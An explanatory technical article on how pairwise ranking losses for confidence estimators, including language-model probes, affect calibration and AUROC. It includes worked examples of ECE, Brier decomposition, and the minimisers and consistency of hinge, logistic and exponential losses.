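# Pairwise ranking losses for confidence estimators and their effect on calibration

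## What do calibration, discrimination and ranking mean for a confidence score?

A confidence estimator is a model, or part of one, that scores how likely a prediction is to be correct. The prediction might be an image classifier's label or a language model's answer. A classifier already assigns a probability to each class, and many systems use the probability of the class it picked as the confidence score. A language model can write out a percentage when prompted. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the frozen language model's internal activations, can also compute a score.

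A confidence score is calibrated if it matches actual accuracy, so that about 70% of answers given 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct from incorrect predictions, whatever their absolute values. Some developers try to improve discrimination by training with a pairwise ranking loss. This loss compares an input the model got right with one it got wrong, and applies a penalty unless the first scores higher by a large enough margin. Training this way can improve discrimination while making the scores less accurate as probabilities.

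### Uses that need an order and uses that need a probability

Confidence scores often decide whether a system answers. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the standard form, a selective classifier, which outputs its prediction if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs that get a prediction, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) studies the same approach in office automation, where the system acts on answers that score above the threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

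A gate of this kind needs the score only to rank answers, provided that someone sets the threshold on graded answers. To reach 95% accuracy, a team sorts the graded answers by score and lowers the threshold as long as the accepted answers stay at least 95% accurate. The resulting threshold has no meaning of its own. For the probe that Alves and Vermeersch trained, it was 0.53, and answers scoring 0.53 or higher were 95% accurate as a group. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) note in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* that a score must lie between 0 and 1 to be calibrated, while any real number can be used for ranking and abstention.

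Other uses depend on the score's actual value. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) considers errors that are not equally bad. If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, the best threshold is 4/(4+1) = 0.8, and if that ratio changes, the new threshold can be calculated the same way. This works only if a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability. With a badly calibrated score, someone has to search for a new threshold on graded data each time the ratio changes. A system that must always answer, and must tell its user how far to trust each answer, also needs a probability.

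### Measuring calibration and discrimination

An estimator is calibrated if, for every score s it gives, predictions with that score have probability s of being correct. Checking this requires a group of cases. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a 1920 table of 123 rain forecasts. It rained after eight (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin m by its size nₘ:

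ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Suppose an estimator scores ten answers. Five get 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five get 0.6, and two of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so ECE is 0.15. The signed calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy on a group. Over all ten answers, it is 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15. A positive gap means the estimator is overconfident on that group, and a negative gap means it is underconfident.

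ECE depends on how the scores are binned. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted observed frequency against forecast probability for rain in Niamey, Niger, and the plots with nine, ten and eleven bins looked drastically different. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel within a bin.

The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random correct prediction scores above a random incorrect one. With n₊ correct and n₋ incorrect predictions, and with ties counted as one half, as in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026),

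AUROC = (number of pairs with s₊ > s₋, plus half the number with s₊ = s₋) / (n₊ · n₋)

AUROC is 0.5 at chance and 1 for a perfect order. Six of the ten answers above are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

### Proper scoring rules

Two further measures compare each score sᵢ directly with its outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if not. The Brier score is the mean squared difference, and log loss is the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

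Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − sᵢ)]

Lower is better for both. The ten answers have a Brier score of 0.225 and a log loss of about 0.65.

The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. They are strictly proper because any other stated probability gives a higher expected loss. For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while stating 0.9 gives 0.25. The expected log loss rises from 0.61 to 0.76.

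Many reasonable-looking losses lack this property. Under the absolute difference |s − y|, the expected loss for the same answer is 0.7 − 0.4s, which is lowest at s = 1, not s = 0.7. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, mention an exponential rule whose best response is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), rather than the probability p.

Proper scoring rules can still rank two imperfect forecasters differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite log loss. Log loss is infinite if a forecaster gives probability zero to even one outcome that then happens.

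### Two extreme estimators

If a model is right 70% of the time and an estimator gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, the estimator is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. But every right answer ties with every wrong one, so AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. DeGroot and Fienberg made the same point about a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day, whom they called well calibrated but "clearly useless".

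A second estimator might give 0.99 to each of the same model's right answers and 0.98 to each wrong one. Its AUROC is then 1, and a threshold of 0.985 removes every error. The scores are terrible as probabilities, though, because answers scored 0.98 are never right. With ten equal-width bins, all the scores fall into the top one, where mean confidence is 0.987 and accuracy is 0.70, so ECE is about 0.29. The Brier score is also about 0.29, worse than the constant estimator's 0.21.

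Which estimator is better depends on how it will be used. Galil and colleagues illustrate this with two models that predict stock movements. The first is 95% accurate and always states 0.95. The second is 40% accurate and states 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. The first scores better on ECE, Brier score and log loss. An investor who can decline to trade should prefer the second, because they can trade only when it states 0.6 and never lose.

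### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score responds to both properties, and a little algebra shows how. Take all predictions that share one score s, and let a be the fraction of them that are right. Their mean squared error is

a(1 − s)² + (1 − a)s² = (s − a)² + a(1 − a)

Averaging over all such groups k, each with nₖ members, gives

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(sₖ − aₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ/n) aₖ(1 − aₖ)

The first sum is the calibration part, which is like ECE but squares each group's gap between confidence and accuracy. The second is the refinement part, which is zero only if the answers in each group are all right or all wrong. For the ten answers, the calibration part is 0.025 and the refinement part is 0.20, for a total of 0.225. The two parts are 0 and 0.21 for the constant estimator, and about 0.29 and 0 for the 0.99/0.98 estimator.

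This split comes from weather forecasting, and Silva Filho and colleagues trace it to work by Sanders in 1963. Allan Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), divided the score into three terms by writing the refinement part as uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the ten answers), and resolution measures how much the groups' accuracies vary around that overall accuracy (0.04). DeGroot and Fienberg later proved that the two-part split holds for every proper scoring rule.

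They also described a second forecaster who, each time the first says x, announces how often rain has followed that forecast. This reduces the calibration part of the loss to zero and leaves the refinement part unchanged. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) states more generally that the refinement part is the lowest score achievable by relabelling the groups without regrouping the cases, and that the same relabelling is best under every proper scoring rule. The calibration part is therefore the part of the loss that relabelling can remove.

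### What an increasing map changes

In the example of ten answers, the relabelling turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.4. ECE falls from 0.15 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.20. AUROC remains 17/24. The reason is general. If g is a strictly increasing function, then g(sᵢ) exceeds g(sⱼ) exactly when sᵢ exceeds sⱼ, and AUROC depends on the scores only through these comparisons. The refinement part does not move either, because the groups keep their members. (Refinement and AUROC are still different things: reversing the order of all scores leaves refinement alone and turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.)

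This invariance makes AUROC useful when the scale of a score is arbitrary. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chooses AUROC over ECE and Brier score on the grounds that the confidence percentages language models state are often mis-scaled. The same invariance prevents AUROC from detecting even severe damage to calibration.

The invariance holds only if the map creates no ties and depends on the score alone. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports that a method which creates ties, by replacing each score with one of about ten values, gave the best calibration overall but lowered AUROC in most cases. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's raw class outputs by one constant, does not meet the second condition when there are three or more classes. The new probability of the top class then depends on the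 other outputs too, so two images can swap places in the ranking. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling mostly improved AUROC across 523 image classifiers.

Alves and Vermeersch measured how much a scorer's performance on one property can differ from its performance on another. They used answers from one language model with two billion parameters, almost all to reading-comprehension questions. They compared eight confidence scorers with a baseline that gives every answer a confidence of 81%, the model's overall accuracy. The last column gives the share of answers that could be accepted without review using each scorer, with 95% of the accepted answers correct.

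| Scorer | AUROC | ECE | Calibration part | Resolution | Brier score | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 62.1% |
| Mean token log-probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 | 15.4% |
| Separate model built for yes/no decisions | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Confidence stated by the model itself | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.0% |
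| Constant | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.0% |

The probe has the worst ECE of the five scorers, but it is the only one that could automate most of the work. Its Brier score ties with the constant's. The probe was underconfident, which Alves and Vermeersch attribute partly to training weights that counted correct answers less. Fitting an increasing S-shaped curve to its scores cut ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and the Brier score to 0.09, the lowest of all eight scorers, with AUROC unchanged. After the same fit, the model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.15. These figures come from a single small model, but for any model, an increasing map preserves the order of the scores and so cannot improve a poor ranking.

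AUROC is only a rough guide to ranking quality at the top of the list. Three other scorers in that experiment, which used only the text of the question and answer, had the same AUROC of 0.80 but could automate 9%, 18% and 23% of the answers at the 95% target.

### Why one should cost the other

The decomposition does not force a trade-off between calibration and discrimination. An estimator can have a calibration part of zero and an AUROC of 1, and a strictly proper loss penalises shortfalls in either property. But the two do not always improve together in training. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) tracked both parts of the log loss while an image classifier trained, and found that they reached their minimums at different times. Neither part was at its minimum when the total loss was lowest, which is where developers usually stop training.

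A ranking loss is less directly tied to probabilities. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add one to log loss when they train a small network to turn raw uncertainty scores into probabilities of correctness. They note that the added term is not a strictly proper scoring rule and does not by itself target the probability of being correct. But a loss that does not depend on the level of the scores need not push that level away from the truth. If calibration and discrimination are separate properties, why should training for one make the other worse?

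## How does a pairwise ranking loss change a confidence score?

A pairwise ranking loss raises the score of one input and lowers the score of another until the gap between the two scores is wide enough. Developers who want a higher AUROC use this loss because they cannot train on AUROC directly.

### Why AUROC gives no gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Each step calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only if tiny changes in the weights change the loss, and they usually don't change AUROC.

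Suppose an estimator scores three right answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.8 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in four of the six right-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 4/6. Raising the 0.7 to 0.79 leaves AUROC at 4/6. Raising it to 0.81 takes AUROC to 5/6, because that right answer now outscores the wrong answer at 0.8. AUROC changes only when a positive and a negative example swap ranks (*Deep Learning for Virtual Screening*, 2020). Between swaps it is flat, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. In *Optimizing ROC Curves with a Sort-Based Surrogate Loss Function*, Hillman and Hocking (2021) say this is why gradient descent cannot optimise AUROC.

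### Smooth substitutes for the count

Let d be the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. A pair's contribution to AUROC jumps from 0 to 1 as d passes zero. A ranking loss replaces this step with a function φ(d) that falls as d grows, and averages it over all pairs of a right answer i and a wrong answer j:

L = (1/(n₊n₋)) Σᵢ Σⱼ φ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The table gives three common choices of φ. The last three columns show the slope for a badly misordered pair, a tied pair and a well-ordered pair, with a hinge margin of 1.

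| Loss | φ(d) | Slope φ′(d) | d = −3 | d = 0 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge with margin m | max(0, m − d) | −1 if d < m, 0 if d > m | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−d)) | −1/(1 + e^d) | −0.95 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Exponential | e^(−d) | −e^(−d) | −20.1 | −1 | −0.05 |

The gradient is φ′(d) for the right answer's score and −φ′(d) for the wrong answer's. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so each pair pushes the right answer up and the wrong answer down with equal force. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes this for RankNet, a method for ranking web search results with the logistic loss, and compares the gradients to "little arrows (or forces)" attached to each result. A result that belongs to many pairs moves by the sum of its pushes.

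The hinge loss has a constant gradient until the correct answer's score exceeds the incorrect answer's by the margin, and zero gradient after that. The logistic loss's gradient shrinks as the gap between the scores widens, but never reaches zero. The exponential loss has such a large gradient on badly misordered pairs that a few wrongly graded answers could dominate training.

Yang and Ying (2022), in *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI*, list eleven substitutes, including these three. One of the eleven is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that can come very close to the original step. *Novel and Efficient Approximations for Zero-One Loss of Linear Classifiers* (2019) explains that a steeper sigmoid approximates the step better but causes large swings in the gradient. A lower value of a substitute does not always mean a better order. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of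 AUC Pairwise Optimization*, proved that, given unlimited data, minimising the logistic or exponential loss leads to the best possible AUROC, but that minimising the hinge loss may not.

### One training step

With a margin of 0.1, the five scores above give these hinge losses:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | d | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
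| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The average loss is 0.5/6, or about 0.083. Only two pairs contribute to it, and both contain the wrong answer scored 0.8. The gradient for that score is therefore +2/6, while the gradients for the right answers scored 0.7 and 0.6 are −1/6 each. The scores 0.9 and 0.3 have zero gradient because every pair they belong to already meets the margin.

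Suppose training could move the scores directly, with a step size of 0.12. After one step, the 0.8 falls to 0.76, the 0.7 rises to 0.72 and the 0.6 rises to 0.62. The loss drops to about 0.063, but AUROC stays at 4/6. AUROC reaches 1 after four steps, and the loss reaches zero after six. The right answers then score 0.9, 0.78 and 0.72, and the wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3.

These steps also improve the Brier score from 0.198 to 0.117, because every score that moved ended up closer to its outcome. So a ranking loss does not necessarily make scores worse as probabilities.

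### What the gradient leaves out

Mean confidence in this example is 0.66 both before the first step and after the last, because each pair raises one score by exactly as much as it lowers the other. Accuracy is 0.60, so the signed calibration gap stays at +0.06.

The size of the gap does not affect the gradient. If all five original scores were 0.2 lower, the estimator would be underconfident by 0.14 instead of overconfident by 0.06, but every difference d would be the same, so the loss and its gradients would be too. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) calls this property translation invariance.

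Log loss works differently. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback*, derive the gradients of both losses for models that predict clicks on advertisements. The gradient of log loss with respect to an answer's log-odds is s − y, the score minus the outcome. Adding these up over n answers gives n times the signed calibration gap. For the five original scores, the sum is

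−0.1 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.3 = +0.3 = 5 × 0.06

The total gradient is positive, so it lowers confidence overall. If all the scores were 0.2 lower, the total would be −0.7 and would raise confidence. With a ranking loss, the gradients add up to zero in both cases.

This explains why a ranking loss does not correct the overall level of confidence, but not why the level should get worse. One reason is that a network's scores do not move independently. Training changes weights, and each weight affects many scores. In Burges's derivation, the gradient for a weight w is the slope of the pair's loss times the difference between the two scores' sensitivities to w:

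∂φ/∂w = φ′(d) · (∂s₊/∂w − ∂s₋/∂w)

A probe with a single weight multiplies one feature x of the model's activations by that weight to give the log-odds. If x is 3 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one, and the weight is 1, the log-odds are 3 and 2, which correspond to confidences of 0.95 and 0.88. A hinge loss on the log-odds with a margin of 2 penalises this pair, and its gradient with respect to the weight is −1 × (3 − 2) = −1. A step of size 0.5 raises the weight to 1.5. The log-odds become 4.5 and 3, which raises the confidences to 0.99 and 0.95.

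The gap in log-odds has widened from 1 to 1.5, as the loss requires. But the wrong answer's confidence has gone up, even though the gradient for its score pushes it down. Many probes also have a bias, a constant added to the log-odds of every answer. Lowering the bias could bring both confidences back down, but it would shift both log-odds equally and leave the gap unchanged, so the bias's gradient under a ranking loss is exactly zero.

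### Which inputs form a pair

The examples so far use outcome pairs, each with a correct answer that should score higher than an incorrect one. Srey and colleagues train their network with the logistic loss on outcome pairs of language-model responses.

Other methods use fixed-direction pairs, where a rule about the two inputs sets the order, rather than one answer being correct and the other incorrect. The rule can use past performance. *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2020) ranks images that the network has usually classified correctly during training above images it has usually misclassified. The rule can also compare an intact input with a degraded copy. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) ranks a question with its image above the same question with the image blacked out, but only for questions that the model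 answered correctly.

Outcome pairs and fixed-direction pairs affect scores differently. Suppose a model is right on 80% of type A questions and 40% of type B questions. For one random question of each type, the chance that only the A answer is right is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the chance that only the B answer is right is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Outcome pairs made from these questions therefore push A's score above B's six times out of seven, and B's above A's the other time. These exceptions limit how far apart the scores move. Fixed-direction pairs that rank A above B always push the same way, so the margin or another term in the loss has to limit the gap.

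*Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (2023) trains classifiers that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text, and requires that confidence not rise when one kind is removed. Applying the loss to every pair, including those already in the right order, made confidence extremely low whenever any input was missing, even though the remaining inputs were sometimes enough for a confident, correct prediction. The final method penalises only pairs in the wrong order.

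Pairs of an intact input and its degraded copy are also less directly connected to AUROC, because they compare each question only with itself. Shifting both of a question's scores by the same amount leaves the ranking loss unchanged but can change how that question ranks against others. Any improvement in separating right answers from wrong ones must therefore come from other loss terms, or from features that the probe learns through the comparison and that also predict correctness.

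### Sampling pairs

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. A training batch with 200 right answers and 56 wrong ones contains 11,200 outcome pairs. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Ranking for CTR Prediction*, use every pair in a batch to train click predictors for the retailer JD.com. Moon and colleagues pair each image with the next one in the batch, and the last with the first, so they have only as many pairs as images. For some losses, a program can cover all pairs without visiting each one. *A Log-linear Gradient Descent Algorithm for Unbalanced Binary Classification* (2023) computes the squared hinge loss in roughly the time it takes to sort the scores.

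Outcome pairs need at least one wrong answer, and a small batch may not contain one. If a model is 95% accurate, about 44% of random batches of 16 answers contain no errors (0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44), and the ranking loss has no gradient on those batches.

Developers can also choose pairs whose order matters most. In *CRFace*, Vesdapunt and Wang (2021) adjust the confidence of a face detector, which may propose thousands of boxes for one photograph. They sort the boxes by confidence and compare neighbours and some boxes further apart, but never boxes from different photographs. The detector uses confidence only to choose among overlapping boxes in one photograph, so it needs only the order within that photograph.

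Vesdapunt and Wang first tried using different losses to train a network to predict how well each box overlapped a real face. Small errors in these predictions put similar boxes in the wrong order. On the hardest test faces, average precision, a measure of detection quality, fell from 91.5% to 90.7% with the best of these losses, but rose to 92.7% with the ranking loss. One of the losses that lowered average precision produced the predictions closest to the true overlaps.

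### Weighting the ranking term

Most confidence estimators combine the ranking loss with a proper scoring rule, usually log loss:

Total loss = log loss + λ · ranking loss

The weight λ scales the ranking gradients relative to the gradients that depend on the scores' actual level. Srey and colleagues use λ = 1 by default. When they varied it, performance was unstable, especially on ECE. Lin and colleagues instead multiply log loss by α and the ranking loss by 1 − α, so α = 0.5 gives the same balance as λ = 1.

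The measure used to choose λ matters too. Zhu and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 2.0, reported the best results and compared models on AUROC, which does not measure calibration. Khanmohammadi and colleagues automatically searched over the ranking weight and the margin, and selected settings by a validation score that combined discrimination with calibration.

The same λ can also have different effects in two systems, because the strength of the ranking term depends on the form of the loss, whether the program sums or averages over pairs, and the scale of the scores.

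### Probabilities or log-odds

Srey and colleagues take the difference d between log-odds, while Khanmohammadi and colleagues take it between probabilities. The choice affects which errors the loss corrects most strongly. A network produces log-odds z and converts them to a probability p, and the slope of that conversion is p(1 − p). A loss on probabilities therefore multiplies each gradient on z by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. With a hinge loss on probabilities, the gradient for a wrong answer is about 25 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5, although the error at 0.99 is more serious. With a hinge loss on log-odds, the gradient is the same for both.

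The log-odds gap that corresponds to a fixed probability margin depends on where the scores lie. A margin of 0.1 is a gap of 0.41 in log-odds between 0.5 and 0.6, but 2.5 between 0.89 and 0.99.

Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, but the difference between their log-odds has no upper limit. The logistic and exponential losses on log-odds can therefore keep falling as the scores spread out, even after all the training pairs are in order. For example, suppose a right answer scores 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. Doubling their log-odds moves the scores to 0.69 and 0.31 and cuts the logistic loss from 0.37 to 0.18.

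Log loss also keeps falling if an estimator separates its training answers perfectly and the scores move towards 0 and 1. But log loss depends on the value of each score, while a ranking loss depends only on the gap between the two scores in a pair. A right answer at 0.99 and a wrong one at 0.90 have the same gap in log-odds as a right answer at 0.10 and a wrong one at 0.01, so a ranking loss on log-odds gives both pairs the same penalty.

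## Are the scores that minimise a ranking loss probabilities?

The answer depends on the loss. Minimising the logistic loss on outcome pairs gives scores equal to the true log-odds plus an unknown constant, so a single correction for that constant turns them into probabilities. Minimising the hinge loss gives score gaps that reflect the margin instead of the true probabilities. Both results assume that the ranking loss is the only term in training, that training data are unlimited, and that the estimator can give any input any score.

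### What AUROC leaves open

If the answers to two inputs have probabilities p and p′ of being right, the chance that only the first is right is p(1 − p′), and the chance that only the second is right is p′(1 − p). The first chance is larger exactly when p is larger than p′. AUROC is therefore highest when the scores put inputs in the order of their true probabilities. Uematsu and Lee's *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking* derives the same order from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical test.

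The true probabilities thus give the best possible AUROC, but so do their squares, their log-odds or any other strictly increasing function of them. A substitute loss φ narrows this choice. If the first input scores higher than the second by d, the two inputs contribute an expected loss of

p(1 − p′) · φ(d) + p′(1 − p) · φ(−d)

and the shape of φ determines which d makes this smallest.

### The logistic loss recovers log-odds

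Suppose a model is right on 80% of the questions in group A and 60% of those in group B. The groups are equally common, and the estimator cannot tell questions within a group apart. For one question from each group, the chance that only A's answer is right is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance that only B's is right is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The expected logistic loss is

0.32 · ln(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.12 · ln(1 + e^d)

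The slope of the expected loss is (−0.32 + 0.12e^d)/(1 + e^d), which is zero when e^d = 0.32/0.12. The gap that minimises the loss is therefore d = ln(0.32/0.12) = 0.98. The log-odds of 0.8 and 0.6 are 1.39 and 0.41, which also differ by 0.98.

The same steps work for any two probabilities:

d = ln[p(1 − p′) / (p′(1 − p))] = ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[p′/(1 − p′)]

The right-hand side is a difference of two terms, each depending on only one input. Setting every score to its input's log-odds therefore gives every pair its best gap. Adding the same constant to all the scores changes no gap, so the shifted scores also minimise the loss. Menon and Williamson (2016) prove in *Bipartite Ranking* that there are no other minimisers.

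Log-odds appear because the logistic ranking loss is log loss applied to the question of which of two answers is right, given that exactly one is. For A and B, the probability that it is A's is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, which is also what a log-odds value of 0.98 gives when converted to a probability. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so minimising it recovers the true probability for the pair, but this is not the probability that either answer is right on its own.

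### Finding the constant

Training might end with scores of 0.98 for A and 0 for B. Treated as log-odds, these scores give confidences of 0.73 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.61, while the model's overall accuracy is 0.70. Adding 0.41 to both scores gives 0.80 and 0.60, which are the true probabilities. Mean confidence rises as the constant grows, so only one constant makes mean confidence equal to overall accuracy. A developer needs only the overall accuracy on a graded sample to find that constant.

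This repair depends on the logistic loss. Uematsu and Lee show that the scores that minimise the exponential loss are half the log-odds plus a constant, so the scores for A and B differ by 0.49. Adding only a constant to match overall accuracy then gives confidences of about 0.75 and 0.65. Doubling the scores before adding the constant restores 0.80 and 0.60.

The repair also depends on the scale of the scores. If the logistic loss compares probabilities instead of log-odds, the gap between A and B that minimises it is still 0.98, but this is now a gap in confidence, and the true gap in probability is only 0.20.

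The result does not hold for fixed-direction pairs. If every pair ranks A above B, the second term of the expected loss is zero, and no finite gap minimises the logistic loss.

### Smooth losses without a fixed conversion

Minimising the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d)², puts A above B by 0.45. Adding a third equally common group, C, on which the model is 40% accurate, creates three pairs. Considered separately, these have loss-minimising gaps of 0.45 between A and B, 0.38 between B and C, and 0.71 between A and C. No set of scores can produce all three gaps, because the first two add up to 0.84, not 0.71. The scores that minimise the total loss put A above B by only 0.41, even though neither group has changed.

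With the logistic loss, the corresponding gaps are 0.98, 0.81 and 1.79, which do add up. Uematsu and Lee prove that the gaps add up only for losses where φ′(−d)/φ′(d) equals e^(d/α) for some positive constant α. The logistic loss has α = 1 and the exponential loss has α = ½. For these losses, the best scores are α times the log-odds, plus a constant. For many other smooth losses, Menon and Williamson show that the scores still increase with the true probability, but the conversion from score to probability depends on the whole mix of inputs. A developer then has to fit the conversion on graded data, as in recalibration.

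### The hinge loss learns the margin

For groups A and B, the expected hinge loss with margin m is

0.32 · max(0, m − d) + 0.12 · max(0, m + d)

While d lies between −m and m, increasing d by one unit lowers the first term by 0.32 and raises the second by 0.12, so the loss falls. Once d passes m, the first term is zero and the second keeps growing, so the loss rises. The minimum is therefore at d = m.

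The same thing happens with any two different accuracies. The table gives the expected loss for m = 1, first for A and B and then for two groups that barely differ.

| Accuracies | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 1.5 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 0.440 | 0.340 | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.360 |
| 61% and 60% | 0.478 | 0.473 | 0.468 | 0.585 | 0.702 |

Both rows are lowest at d = 1. Under the logistic loss, the best gap would be 0.98 for the first two groups and 0.04 for the second two. The hinge gap shows which group is more accurate, but not by how much. If the scores are probabilities, A will score 0.1 above B with a margin of 0.1, and 0.3 above B with a margin of 0.3. The true difference of 0.2 has no effect on either result.

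### When the hinge loss also loses the order

With only two groups, the scores are at least in the right order, and a map fitted on graded data could still recover both accuracies. With three groups, the scores that minimise the hinge loss can fail even to rank the groups correctly. Suppose three equally common groups have accuracies of 50%, 55% and 80%, and the margin is 1. The expected losses for the three pairs of groups add up to 0.97 if each group scores one margin above the next less accurate one, but only 0.92 if the 50% and 55% groups tie and the 80% group scores one margin above both.

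Lowering the 50% group to a full margin below the 55% group reduces the loss on pairs between them by 0.05. But it widens the gap between the 50% and 80% groups from 1 to 2. In 10% of pairings between those groups, only the answer from the 50% group is right, and the loss on each of these rises by 1. This adds 0.10, twice the reduction. Separating the lower two groups by raising the 55% group towards the 80% group instead adds even more.

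The tie lowers AUROC from 0.641, the best possible here, to 0.629. It also limits later recalibration, because any map from scores to probabilities must give both tied groups the same value, which is 52.5% at best.

Uematsu and Lee prove that the scores rise in steps whenever the minimiser is unique up to an added constant. Inputs that are neighbours in the true order then differ in score by either zero or exactly one margin, so groups with different accuracies can have the same score.

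### Which losses lead to the best AUROC

A pairwise loss is consistent with AUROC if driving its expected value to its minimum also drives AUROC to its maximum, whatever the distribution of inputs. Consistency matters in practice because, as *Ranking with Abstention* (2023) notes, well-known ranking algorithms rely on pairwise losses. RankBoost uses the exponential loss, and ranking support vector machines use the hinge loss.

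Gao and Zhou prove that a loss is consistent if φ is convex, non-increasing and differentiable, with a negative slope at d = 0. The hinge loss meets all of these conditions except differentiability, because it has a corner at d = m, where its slope jumps from −1 to 0. Rounding off that corner, even over an arbitrarily short interval, makes the loss consistent.

| Pairwise loss | Consistent with AUROC? | Scores at the minimum |
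|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Yes | Log-odds plus a constant |
| Exponential | Yes | Half the log-odds plus a constant |
| Squared hinge | Yes | Right order, but gaps depend on the mix of inputs |
| Hinge | No | Neighbours differ by zero or one margin |
| Absolute value of 1 − d | No | Can tie groups with different accuracies |

Checking a loss on one pair of inputs at a time does not establish consistency. With only two groups, minimising the hinge loss always gives the better group the higher score. This guarantee fails with three groups because the same set of scores has to order every pair. Gao and Zhou call a loss that passes the two-group check "calibrated", which is a different property from calibrated confidence.

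They also identify a case in which the hinge loss is consistent. If the input fully determines whether the answer is right, every true probability is 0 or 1, and the loss is zero when every right answer scores above every wrong one by at least the margin. A confidence estimator rarely has this much information, and one that did would have little need to output probabilities.

### Proper scoring rules also improve the order

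Conversely, minimising an ordinary loss such as log loss, which never compares two answers, also produces the best ranking, because the loss is lowest at the true probabilities and these give the best AUROC. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2018) proves the more useful result that an estimator close to the minimum loss is also close to the best AUROC.

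The result uses two kinds of regret. Ranking regret is the best achievable AUROC minus the estimator's AUROC. Loss regret is the estimator's expected loss minus the lowest achievable expected loss. It also requires the loss to be strongly proper, which sets a minimum penalty for stating the wrong probability. If the true probability is p and the estimator states q, a loss is strongly proper with constant λ when the expected loss exceeds its minimum by at least

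(λ/2)(p − q)²

For the Brier score, the excess is exactly (p − q)², so λ = 2. For log loss, λ = 4. If the true probability is 0.7 and the estimator outputs 0.9, the expected log loss rises by 0.15, which is above the guaranteed minimum of 2 × 0.2² = 0.08.

With r as the model's overall accuracy, the bound is

ranking regret ≤ [1 / (r(1 − r))] · √[(2/λ) · loss regret]

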